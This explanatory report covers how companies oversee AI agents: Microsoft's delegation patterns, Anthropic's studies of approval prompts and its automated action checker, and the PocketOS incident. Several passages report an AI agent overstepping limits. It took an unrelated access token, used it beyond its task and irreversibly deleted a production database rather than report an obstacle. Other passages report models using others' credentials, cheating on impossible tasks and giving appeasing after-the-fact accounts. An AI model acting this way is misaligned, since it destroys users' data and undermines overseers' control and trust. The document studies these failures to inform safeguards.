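Measuring success is difficult too. The supplier's answer may take weeks and will depend on much besides the letter. If the shop measures only the compensation, the agent has a reason to threaten a supplier the shop needs. The most important feedback comes from the supplier, after the shop has sent a letter it can't take back. A second AI system could score the draft against a checklist, but someone would have to write the checklist, and a high score wouldn't show how the supplier will react. The Work Trend Index classes this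 kind of drafting, where tone and framing need judgement, as collaboration.

The shop can still divide the job. An agent could count the returns, find the contract clause and check the figures in the final version, while an employee edits the letter. The answer might also change with volume. A company that sends thousands of similar payment reminders can compare the replies to different versions and gradually develop a measure of what works, which the shop can't do with one important letter to one supplier.

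Microsoft says the choice of pattern depends less on how important the work is than on how clearly someone has defined it. This is reasonable advice for judging whether an agent can do the work without help, but poor advice for deciding whether to let it, because the three conditions leave out how much harm an error could do and whether anyone could undo it. For example, an instruction to pay an invoice can be clear, the amount is easy to measure, and the bank confirms the payment automatically. But if a criminal sent the invoice, the agent can meet all three conditions and still lose the money. Payments that meet Microsoft's conditions may therefore still need a limit.

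### A diagnostic or a progression?

Microsoft calls the patterns "a diagnostic, not a progression", meaning that leaders should ask which one fits a particular kind of work. But in the same article, Microsoft says that software development went through the patterns in roughly four years, that each was possible only because of the one before, and that "the same progression" is now taking months in other kinds of office work.

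The two accounts are compatible if the history describes tools, which did become able to do more, and the diagnostic describes a particular task. A task may suit the author pattern even when an orchestrator's tools are available. For example, a person might write something themselves because they need the practice.

Data from software development supports the history. Constantin (2026) reports in *GitHub Universe* that agents now start 40% of pull requests on GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code. The figure was 17% in March 2026, according to Antena 3's *„90% din ce fac a fost deja înlocuit”*. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Nadi, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests with public work sessions, all written by GitHub's agent, Copilot. No person intervened in 58% of them. When developers did intervene, they typically did so only twice, often with a small, focused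 request. Copilot's run after the first intervention was 8.4 minutes shorter than its initial run, which suggests that it had done most of the work before anyone intervened.

That looks like the director pattern, but it doesn't show that the pattern worked well. The sample includes pull requests that nobody merged, so a developer who didn't intervene may have been satisfied or may have given up. Nadi also found developers who had to repeat their guidance, sometimes across several attempts at the same change.

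There is less reason to expect other professions to follow the same path. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for Copilot and agents, said in a November 2026 interview that the industry had fitted AI too closely to the way software engineers work, at the expense of other office work. According to Antena 3, he explained that a programmer can work alone for days and then submit a change, but a salesperson who spoke to nobody for days would probably be bad at the job. Sales and finance may therefore have fewer natural points at which to hand over a complete task and check it later.

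Microsoft also describes work moving in only one direction, toward less oversight. It says that work that belongs with an editor today may belong with a director in a year, and that some work doesn't meet the conditions "yet". Its article gives no reasons for moving work back. A useful diagnostic would include some, such as events that trigger an early review of an agent's autonomy. A Microsoft adoption guide presents the whole change to a company as a journey in phases, which makes it easy for managers to treat a return to closer oversight as failure.

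Microsoft has a commercial interest in companies delegating more work to agents. The post that introduced the patterns also promotes Copilot Cowork, a product for delegating work, and Agent 365, a product for managing agents. Infobae's *Cuando la inteligencia artificial deja de esperar instrucciones* (2026) reports that Microsoft charges per user for routine tasks but by usage for agents and longer processes, so it can earn more as its customers delegate more. Microsoft's advice that companies should not move every task to the fourth pattern is more credible because it runs against this interest. Its prediction that more and more work will move towards agents deserves more caution.

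### What the Work Trend Index measured

Microsoft presents the patterns alongside the 2026 Work Trend Index, its annual study of office work. A research firm surveyed 20,000 office workers online between February and April 2026, with 2,000 in each of 10 countries. The survey included people who used generative AI for work less than once a month but excluded those who never did, so the results don't represent office workers in general.

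Of those surveyed, 58% said they were producing work they couldn't have produced a year earlier. Among "Frontier Professionals", the 16% whom Microsoft considers the most advanced users, the figure was 80%, which implies about 54% for everyone else. This gap doesn't show that advanced use caused the improvement. Microsoft chose the group based on people's own reports of using agents for complex work, redesigning how they work and taking part in shared AI practices. People who are enthusiastic about AI may be more likely to report these things and to say that it has helped them.

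The same problem affects Microsoft's finding that organisational factors, such as culture and support from managers, account for more than twice as much of AI's reported impact as individual ones (67% against 32%). The figures come from a statistical model that ranks 29 factors by how well they predict workers' own ratings of what AI does for them. Each worker reported on both the factors and the impact in one sitting. In its methodology, Microsoft calls the results "statistical associations, not causal effects". Milanesi (2026), in *Microsoft's New Work Data Has a Surprise*, adds that a company with a strong AI culture may have a stronger culture in general. She also points out that the Frontier group leans towards technology, finance and larger companies.

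Self-reports are better evidence of what people experience. Only 13% said their employer rewards them for reinventing work with AI even if results fall short, while 65% feared falling behind if they didn't adapt quickly. Those answers suggest pressure to hand work over before it is ready. Preparation also appears uneven, since 54% of Frontier Professionals said their teams discuss quality standards for AI-assisted work, compared with 29% of other users. Teams that have never discussed these standards are unlikely to have a measurable definition of good work.

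The survey provides very little evidence about the quality of oversight. About 86% of respondents said they treat AI output as a starting point and stay responsible for the thinking. A clerk who approves refunds after a glance could sincerely say the same, because people don't always notice their own automation complacency. To measure how well people check AI output, researchers would have to put known errors into it and count how many are caught.

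Microsoft also analysed data from its own software, which avoids the problems of self-report but covers narrower questions. In about 105,000 Copilot chats from one week in February 2026, all from North America, cognitive work such as analysis and problem-solving made up 49% of what users were trying to do. The number of active agents in Microsoft 365, the company's office software, rose fifteenfold in a year. An agent counts as active if someone uses it on a single day in a 28-day period, or if it completes one run by itself. The rise could therefore include many agents that people tried once, and it doesn't show how much work the agents finished or whether anyone checked that work.

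Neither the survey nor the usage data measures the four patterns, so the Work Trend Index can't show that teams make fewer mistakes when they match work to the recommended pattern. Researchers could test this directly by giving similar tasks to people working as editors and as directors, then comparing the time they spent and the errors that reached customers.

### Reviewing more work than anyone can read

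Microsoft argues that review systems must scale with delegation because accountability does not. Someone who gives agents a hundred times as much work is still responsible for all of it, but has no more time to check it. If 1% of an agent's outputs are wrong, 50 outputs a week will produce about one error every two weeks, which a careful person has a fair chance of finding. At 5,000 outputs a week, there will be about 50 errors a week, and nobody can read everything to find them.

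One of Microsoft's own teams has reached that scale. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) reports that nine engineers handled 1,211 pull requests in a day. That is about 135 each, or one every three and a half minutes for eight hours if they did nothing else. They could not have read every change closely at that rate, so the team must have relied heavily on automated checks. Even if a person formally approved each pull request, in practice the engineers were trusting the system that produced and tested the changes, which is the orchestrator pattern.

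At Abnormal, by contrast, more than 160 engineers approved the roughly 360 changes that its agents had merged since late April, only two or three each. The agents work on many tickets at once, as an orchestrator's would, but a person must approve every change to the live software, and each engineer has few enough to read them properly. Abnormal's engineers are therefore directors when classified by the unit of sign-off, although classifying by tools alone would put both companies in the same pattern.

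Microsoft wants review systems to include checks, dashboards and feedback that let one person "stay confident" across a lot of parallel work. The number of errors that get past the checks is a better target than confidence, which can rise without a meaningful gain in accuracy, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found. A team can estimate that number by having someone examine a random sample of finished work.

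But the sample has to be large enough. If an employee checks 50 of the day's 1,000 refunds and finds no mistakes, the usual 95% confidence limit still allows for more than 50 bad refunds in the batch. Checking 300 and finding none would lower that limit to fewer than 10. A small sample can reveal that an agent is failing badly, but it can't show that failures are rare. The shop should therefore check every large or unusual refund and use random samples for the rest.

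Someone also has to act on what the checks find. In his newsletter article *One function wrote the AI playbook*, Microsoft marketing executive Jared Spataro acknowledges that once agents work in the director or orchestrator pattern, it becomes difficult to say who is responsible for what they do. The Work Trend Index lists three questions for companies to settle: who reviews the agents' performance, who has the authority to change how they work, and how one team's success can spread to others. Companies should also decide who can stop the agents, including at night and at weekends, when they may still be working.

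## What approving each action catches in a coding agent

People who can't read every finished change might try to stop bad ones earlier by approving each action before the agent takes it. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked permission by default before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic has published two studies of how people handle those requests. In the first, users turned them off more often as they gained experience. In the second, people who answered them approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

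### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measures Claude Code sessions in *turns*. A turn begins when the agent starts work on an instruction and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

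Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that people oversee the agent differently as they gain experience. New users are in the loop. They check each action at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users are on the loop, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

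The higher interruption rate is only weak evidence that experienced users watch carefully. A new user who rejects a command at the prompt stops the agent without it counting as an interruption, so some of the experienced users' extra interruptions may be objections that new users make at the prompt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings push new users towards approving each action. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

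The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users intervene in fewer than 10% of turns. Most turns are short and many need no correction, so the low rate doesn't prove that users are neglecting oversight. To judge that, we would need to know how many turns needed an interruption and didn't get one.

Approving every action means answering many prompts, which is a practical reason to turn them off. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed 400,000 sessions in which people made most of the planning decisions, and found that each instruction set off about 10 actions on average. Sessions that showed expert knowledge of the task averaged 12 actions per instruction, compared with five for novices, so the people best able to judge an agent's work have the most actions to approve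 for each instruction.

### Why the agent stops and why people stop it

Anthropic also used Claude, its AI model, to sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause. These were the most common reasons:

| Why the agent stopped itself | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
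| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons for interrupting the agent. Some interruptions may have done so, but they would be counted as corrections or fall in the 32% that the table leaves out. Most of the listed interruptions steer the work or end it early, which is useful supervision but not a safety check.

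Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code also stopped itself more often than people interrupted it.

Independent data shows a different pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. The two studies cover different groups of users and may count stops differently. Even so, an owner shouldn't assume that an agent will ask whenever it ought to.

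The February study has other limits. It covers one company's models and, for Claude Code, mostly software work, where people can test the results. Claude classified its own behaviour, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying sessions to check. Most importantly, the study counts approvals and interruptions but doesn't measure how many bad actions they prevented, which Anthropic's August trial did.

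### One dangerous command for each tester

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The prompt changed only the displayed text, so approving it did no damage.

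The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated check that Anthropic had built to replace the prompts blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate didn't change with session length.

The check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked only six that the check allowed. Using both would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, and let 110 through. Adding a person to the check would therefore have raised the share blocked by little more than half a percentage point.

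People who answer too many of these prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem usually called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's figures from ordinary use are consistent with this, since users approve 97% of requests to take a single action, but a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. The testers' approval of 86% of clearly dangerous commands is stronger evidence of inattention.

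Many users had already stopped answering some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off. A company that lists "a person approves each action" as a safeguard may therefore be relying on a check its engineers have turned off.

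Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. This suggests that people read plans and have opinions about them. The 39% figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch, because someone can reject a safe plan after deciding on a different approach.

Approving a good plan doesn't rule out a bad command, because the dangerous details may appear only when the agent acts. For example, "remove unused test data" sounds harmless, but the agent may later run the deletion on the wrong database. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

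### How far to trust the trial

The trial's main strength is that it planted known errors and counted how many of them the testers caught. It also had more than a thousand testers, so chance is a small concern. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate among similar people is about 12% to 16%.

It is less clear how well the testers represent engineers at work. The code wasn't theirs, and they wouldn't have had to explain a lost database to colleagues. An engineer who owns the system has more reason to read the prompt and a better chance of recognising a dangerous command. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Engineers would have to catch more than six times as many commands as the testers did to match the automated check, and it would be surprising if owning the system made that much difference.

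The fall from 17% to 5% also calls for caution. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the trial compares different people at different points in their sessions. The late group may have contained more hasty people, because testers who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Fatigue probably explains part of the decline, but the trial can't show how much.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. The vendor ran the sessions, but Anthropic commissioned the trial, built the automated check and benefits when customers leave its agent running for longer. If the chosen commands closely resembled the check's own rules, the results would overstate how well the check works. An independent group could repeat the trial on engineers' own projects, with dangerous commands that neither the engineers nor the check's developers had seen.

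Evidence from real work suggests the same. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, looking for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users had chosen their own mode, and a model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in either mode overall.

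### An automated check with a stop condition

The automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode and describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, since neither is likely to do lasting damage. For most other actions, a fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. A second stage then reasons more carefully about whatever the first flagged.

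The check reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to get an action allowed. A person at an approval prompt can still be swayed by a convincing explanation.

In an early test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the check blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. That sample is small, and some of the 52 came from cases an employee had refused, so people had already caught those.

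In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a pull request, and the check treated this vague request as permission when the agent tried to overwrite the code's shared history. The user is best placed to judge whether they agreed, because only they know what they meant.

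This helps explain why Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on, even though people caught so little in the trial. An engineer who reviews one planned database change has time to read it and knows what should happen. The trial tested only people answering one prompt after another, so it gives no reason to stop reviewing high-stakes changes individually.

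When the check blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval. If no one is available to ask, it ends the run. The limit of three catches an agent that keeps trying to get past the same obstacle, and the session limit catches one that tries different risky actions between harmless ones.

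At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions before being blocked by mistake 20 times. Three mistaken blocks in a row would be extremely rare if each were independent, but an agent that retries a similar command may well be blocked by mistake again. Reaching either limit is therefore a good sign that something is wrong.

However, the rule has a serious gap because it counts only the actions that the check blocks and misses dangerous ones that the check allows. It also returns control through the same approval prompts that people answered badly in the trial. A person may read more carefully when a prompt appears only after a run of blocked actions, but Anthropic's trial didn't test this. The prompt would be more useful if it listed what the check had blocked and why.

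Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that the check is better than constant approvals, but notes that it still let through 11% of the trial's dangerous commands. He worries more about *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks on three of Anthropic's models succeeded with the check running. But even with permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the protection in that test came from the models themselves.

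Anthropic made the check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Users may not always know whether they or an automated reviewer will be approving an action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that Claude, when set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking the user, after an automated reviewer had approved it. A draft is easy to delete, but people who believe they are approving every action should know when software is approving some of them instead.

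### What a review is worth

Whether to ask a person to approve an action depends on the cost of their time and on what they catch. The value of reviewing one action is the chance that it is harmful, times the cost of the harm, times the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches.

Suppose one action in 10,000 would cost a company $50,000, an average loss of $5 per action. A review that catches 13.6% of harmful actions saves an average of $0.68. If the review takes ten seconds and the engineer costs $100 an hour, it costs $0.28, so it is worth doing. After 50 prompts, when the engineer catches only 5%, a review saves $0.25, which is less than it costs. The break-even catch rate is about 5.6%.

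| Review of each action | Harmful actions caught | Average saving per action |
|---|---|---|
| Person, early in a session | 17% | $0.85 |
| Person, average in the trial | 13.6% | $0.68 |
| Person, after 50 prompts | 5% | $0.25 |
| Automated check | 89% | $4.45 |
| Person, in addition to the automated check | 0.6% more | $0.03 |

The last row matters most to a company that already uses an automated check. In the trial, people caught six commands that the check had missed, out of 1,053. At that rate, also asking an engineer to approve every action would save about $0.03 and cost $0.28.

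The comparison is a little unfair to tired reviewers, who probably spend less than ten seconds on each prompt. If a glance takes two seconds, it costs less than $0.06, and catching even 5% would pay for it. But the calculation omits the time an agent spends waiting and the effort of returning to interrupted work, which both make frequent prompts more expensive.

The answer also depends heavily on the invented figures. At the trial's average rate, a review saves less than a cent if the worst likely mistake costs $500, but $68 if it costs $5 million. In the second case, even a tired engineer should keep reading. To use this method, an owner should estimate the losses for each class of action and measure how many planted errors the company's own reviewers catch.

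### How oversight wears down the overseer

The decline in attention is much older than coding agents. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in computer-controlled industrial plants. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves a person to watch for faults and take control when it fails. But the skill and awareness of the situation needed to take control fade in a person who mostly watches, as they do in air traffic controllers who seldom work by hand. More capable automation therefore leaves the person less prepared for the rare times they must take over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

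Approval fatigue, which comes from too many prompts, and automation complacency, which comes from too few failures, both contribute to this decline. Sending fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but it won't fix complacency if every command turns out to be harmless. The August trial can't separate the two effects, since a tester who had answered 50 prompts had also seen 50 harmless commands.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that supervising an agent is demanding because the person has to follow its plan, understand each action and foresee the consequences, often while using it for their own work. Extended use of AI then weakens the skills this requires, as people do less of the underlying work. They also argue that if developers train an agent on users'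 approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training can reward confident summaries over accurate ones.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The August trial supports the claim that attention falls within a session. For the loss of skill over months, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research in other settings. In one study they cite, from Polish colonoscopy centres in 2025, the rate at which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. This is worrying if people are expected to take over from agents, but the study was observational, so another change over the same period may explain the fall. It is plausible that tired users lead to badly trained agents, but this remains a hypothesis.

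One of several remedies Mitchell and colleagues recommend is friction, a small amount of deliberate work before a person can approve something. For instance, a reviewer might have to record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what assumption their approval depends on. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that designs of this kind reduced overreliance on wrong AI advice compared with simply showing an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Users who dislike friction may switch it off, as many did with Claude Code's prompts, so it works best in small amounts.

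Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. In a 1996 flight-simulation experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy, participants who monitored an automated engine display missed many of its failures. After doing the monitoring task by hand for ten minutes, they caught significantly more failures once the automation resumed. A short period of manual work may therefore restore some attention, but ten minutes may not have the same effect on an engineer supervising a coding agent.

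Practice means regularly doing the work without AI, so that people keep the knowledge they need to judge the AI's work. The colonoscopy study suggests that skills can fade, but it didn't test whether regular practice would preserve them. For a software team, practice might mean that each engineer sometimes diagnoses a fault or restores a backup without the agent. This habit is easy to abandon because it takes time every month but helps only in an emergency.

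Organisations can test whether any of these remedies works by planting harmless errors and counting how many of them reviewers catch, as airport security staff do with false images of weapons in X-ray scans. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests, with the planted action blocked before it can take effect. It also suggests recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If approval has become a formality, the approver has become an observer in Feng and colleagues' terms, and the agent has more autonomy than company policy states.

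Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know that rejections count in their favour may also start rejecting good work. The results are more useful for deciding when reviewers need a break or fewer prompts than for ranking them.

Some people expect the problem to fade as users get used to agents, just as they learned when to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people information to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions partway through a plan. Their reply is convincing for fast-moving work, but it doesn't rule out adaptation, since the experienced users in Anthropic's February study had adapted by no longer trying to approve every action.

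### Approving less and intervening more

Anthropic defends that choice by arguing that effective oversight requires people to be in a position to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The distinction matters for law as well as product design because the EU's AI Act expects people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to intervene and to guard against relying too much on those systems.

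The August trial strongly supports half of this argument, because requiring approval for every action caught very little. Neither study tests the other half. Anthropic hasn't measured how many dangerous actions people stop when they watch an agent without approving each step. There are reasons to expect a low number, since an agent can delete a file before anyone has read the command, and Bainbridge's irony applies to a person who watches as much as to one who approves each step. Researchers could test this by repeating the trial with people who can interrupt at any time but see no approval prompts.

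People can also intervene by checking the agent's work after each turn. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, reporting a failure or rejecting its work. The rate was roughly the same when the agent wrote nearly all the code, but those sessions introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per thousand lines of code, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, so the agent may not be the only cause. Still, frequent correction evidently didn't remove the weaknesses, perhaps because people notice a broken feature much more easily than a hidden security hole.

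Most code changes can be checked later, because developers keep earlier versions and can test a change before releasing it. Irreversible actions still need approval first, but they may be rare enough for people to review properly. Of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models in the February study, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible. This is a rough estimate based on limited context. About half of the actions were in software engineering, so the share could be higher in other kinds of work.

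In the earlier illustration, if a company asks for approval only of irreversible actions, and these are 0.8% of the total, an engineer sees eight prompts for every 1,000 actions. If all the $50,000 mistakes are among them, one prompt in 80 is harmful, and the average loss per prompt is $625. A review that catches 13.6% of the mistakes is worth $85, enough to pay for about 50 minutes of the engineer's time. Using that time to check what the command will affect and whether a backup exists should catch far more mistakes than a glance would.

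The saving depends on identifying irreversible actions before the agent reaches them, and on having the system that carries them out enforce the pause.

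## The deletion of PocketOS's production database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental businesses. No system stopped the deletion command to wait for a person's approval. Railway, the company that hosted the database, recovered the data about two days later and then made such deletions reversible.

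### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

The fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted the next day. The agent was Cursor, a coding product, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the *staging environment*, where developers test changes before moving them to production. In staging, the agent met a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details that software uses to reach a service. Crane describes what happened next:

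1. Instead of reporting the mismatch, the agent set out to fix it by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage on Railway's servers.
2. It looked for an access *token*, a string of characters that lets a program give commands to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It used the token to send a delete command through Railway's *API*, the channel through which programs control the service.
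4. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume at once. The volume held the production database, and its backups disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but the newest backup he could reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's newest customers had no accounts in the restored database, although Stripe was still billing them.

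More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took about 30 minutes once the two men were in contact, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Most of the outage was therefore spent waiting for someone who could restore the data. A company that relies on its host to undo an agent's mistakes should find out in advance whom to call and how quickly they will respond.

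Some reports give the wrong date. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives it as "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday, and Crane posted his account that day.

### Who can vouch for what

Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms the most important technical facts: the agent found a token on the user's machine, the token had the widest access Railway offers, and the API deleted the volume immediately. Railway could check the token and the command in its own records.

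The staging task, the mismatch, the token's original purpose and the harm to customers are all based on Crane's account. He blamed both Cursor and Railway and had contacted a lawyer, so he had a reason to stress their failures. But his account is more credible because it includes facts that reflect badly on PocketOS, such as a powerful token left in an ordinary file.

Crane and Railway disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab replied that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. Either way, one command cut PocketOS off from both its database and its recent backups for two days.

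Cooper told ABC News that the agent had used a "legacy endpoint", an older route into the system. The route was less obscure than this suggests, as Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* listed the delete command among its ordinary examples that month, with a warning that deletion was permanent.

The agent's own explanation is the weakest evidence. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. It wrote this answer, which Crane called a confession, after the event and in response to a question that already implied fault. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that models generate text from patterns in their training and the conversation, and that agents can write what will appease the user. Crane could compare the quoted rules with his own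 files, but he couldn't verify that the agent had guessed. A log of every file the agent read and every command it ran would be better evidence, since it would show whether the agent looked up which environment the volume belonged to.

Anthropic's tests give firmer evidence about the agent's search for a token, which fits a pattern the company had published two months before the incident. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an employee asking the model to submit a code change when the model wasn't logged in to GitHub. Instead of asking the employee to log in, the model searched for a token, found one that it had identified as someone else's, and used it. In another case it used a Slack token to post a message from an employee's account. Anthropic also found the model less likely than earlier models to take directly destructive actions, so the deletion was probably less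 typical than the search.

### Where a limit would have changed the outcome

The agent's first chance to stop came when it encountered the credential mismatch. If it had reported the mismatch, an engineer could have corrected the credentials. Stopping at this point depends on the agent unless other software detects rejected logins and pauses the run.

The next chance to prevent the deletion came during the agent's search, when it could read a file unrelated to its work that contained a usable token. PocketOS could have run the agent on a separate machine holding only the staging code, and kept its tokens in a password store that the agent couldn't open.

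Finding the token would have done no harm if its permissions had been narrow enough. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively unlimited, while Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed but that Railway didn't make the choice obvious when customers created a token. Both could have a point, because Railway's *Public API* describes ways to limit where a token works but not what an ordinary token can do. A customer can limit a token to one workspace, or to one environment within a project, but the guide gives no way to allow, for example, changes to domains but not deletions. If Crane had created a token for the production environment alone, it might still have been able to delete the production volume. Customers had noticed the problem, and in a forum thread started by mariocodesforfun, one asked for read-only tokens to have more peace of mind when using AI agents.

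Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through a service that uses short-lived permissions for chosen projects and leaves no token on the computer. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that the service's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

Even with an unlimited token, a pause before deletion would have saved the database. Crane wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. One of his suggestions is typing the volume's name, but an agent could do that too. A code sent to a person's phone would work better, provided the agent can't read the messages. Production databases are deleted rarely enough that a person could review each request carefully.

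Separate backups would have let PocketOS recover without waiting for Railway. Railway had already published a warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so PocketOS could have known it needed another copy. A separate backup doesn't prevent an outage, though, and the company still loses any changes made since the last backup.

### Why written instructions weren't enough

PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and Cursor's product added its own. The rule the agent quoted afterwards forbade destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, so the rule didn't literally cover commands to Railway. A careful engineer would apply the rule to anything equally destructive, but a language model might not.

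A broader instruction never to delete production data would also have failed if the agent really did treat the volume as part of staging. An instruction works only if the agent recognises that it applies and then follows it. An enforced permission doesn't rely on the agent's judgement or compliance. Railway's server checks the token against each requested action, so a token limited to staging can't reach a production volume, whatever the agent has concluded.

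Anthropic measured how much an instruction helps in a related situation by giving Claude Opus 4.6 coding tasks that were impossible to complete. The right response was to give up and say so. The model cheated on 50% of the tasks with minimal instructions, and on 23% when explicitly told not to cheat and to report an unreasonable task. Cheating on a test is different from deleting a database, but both begin with an agent that meets an obstacle and works around it instead of reporting it. Such an instruction is worth writing, but it's not enough to protect a company's only database.

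An earlier case involved the same weakness. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Replit's agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The freeze evidently hadn't removed the agent's ability to make changes.

Newer models are less likely to do this. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8% for the later Claude Mythos Preview on a test of destructive actions in production. At the lower rate, 1,000 situations like those in the test would still produce about eight failures. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5, released after Mythos Preview, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

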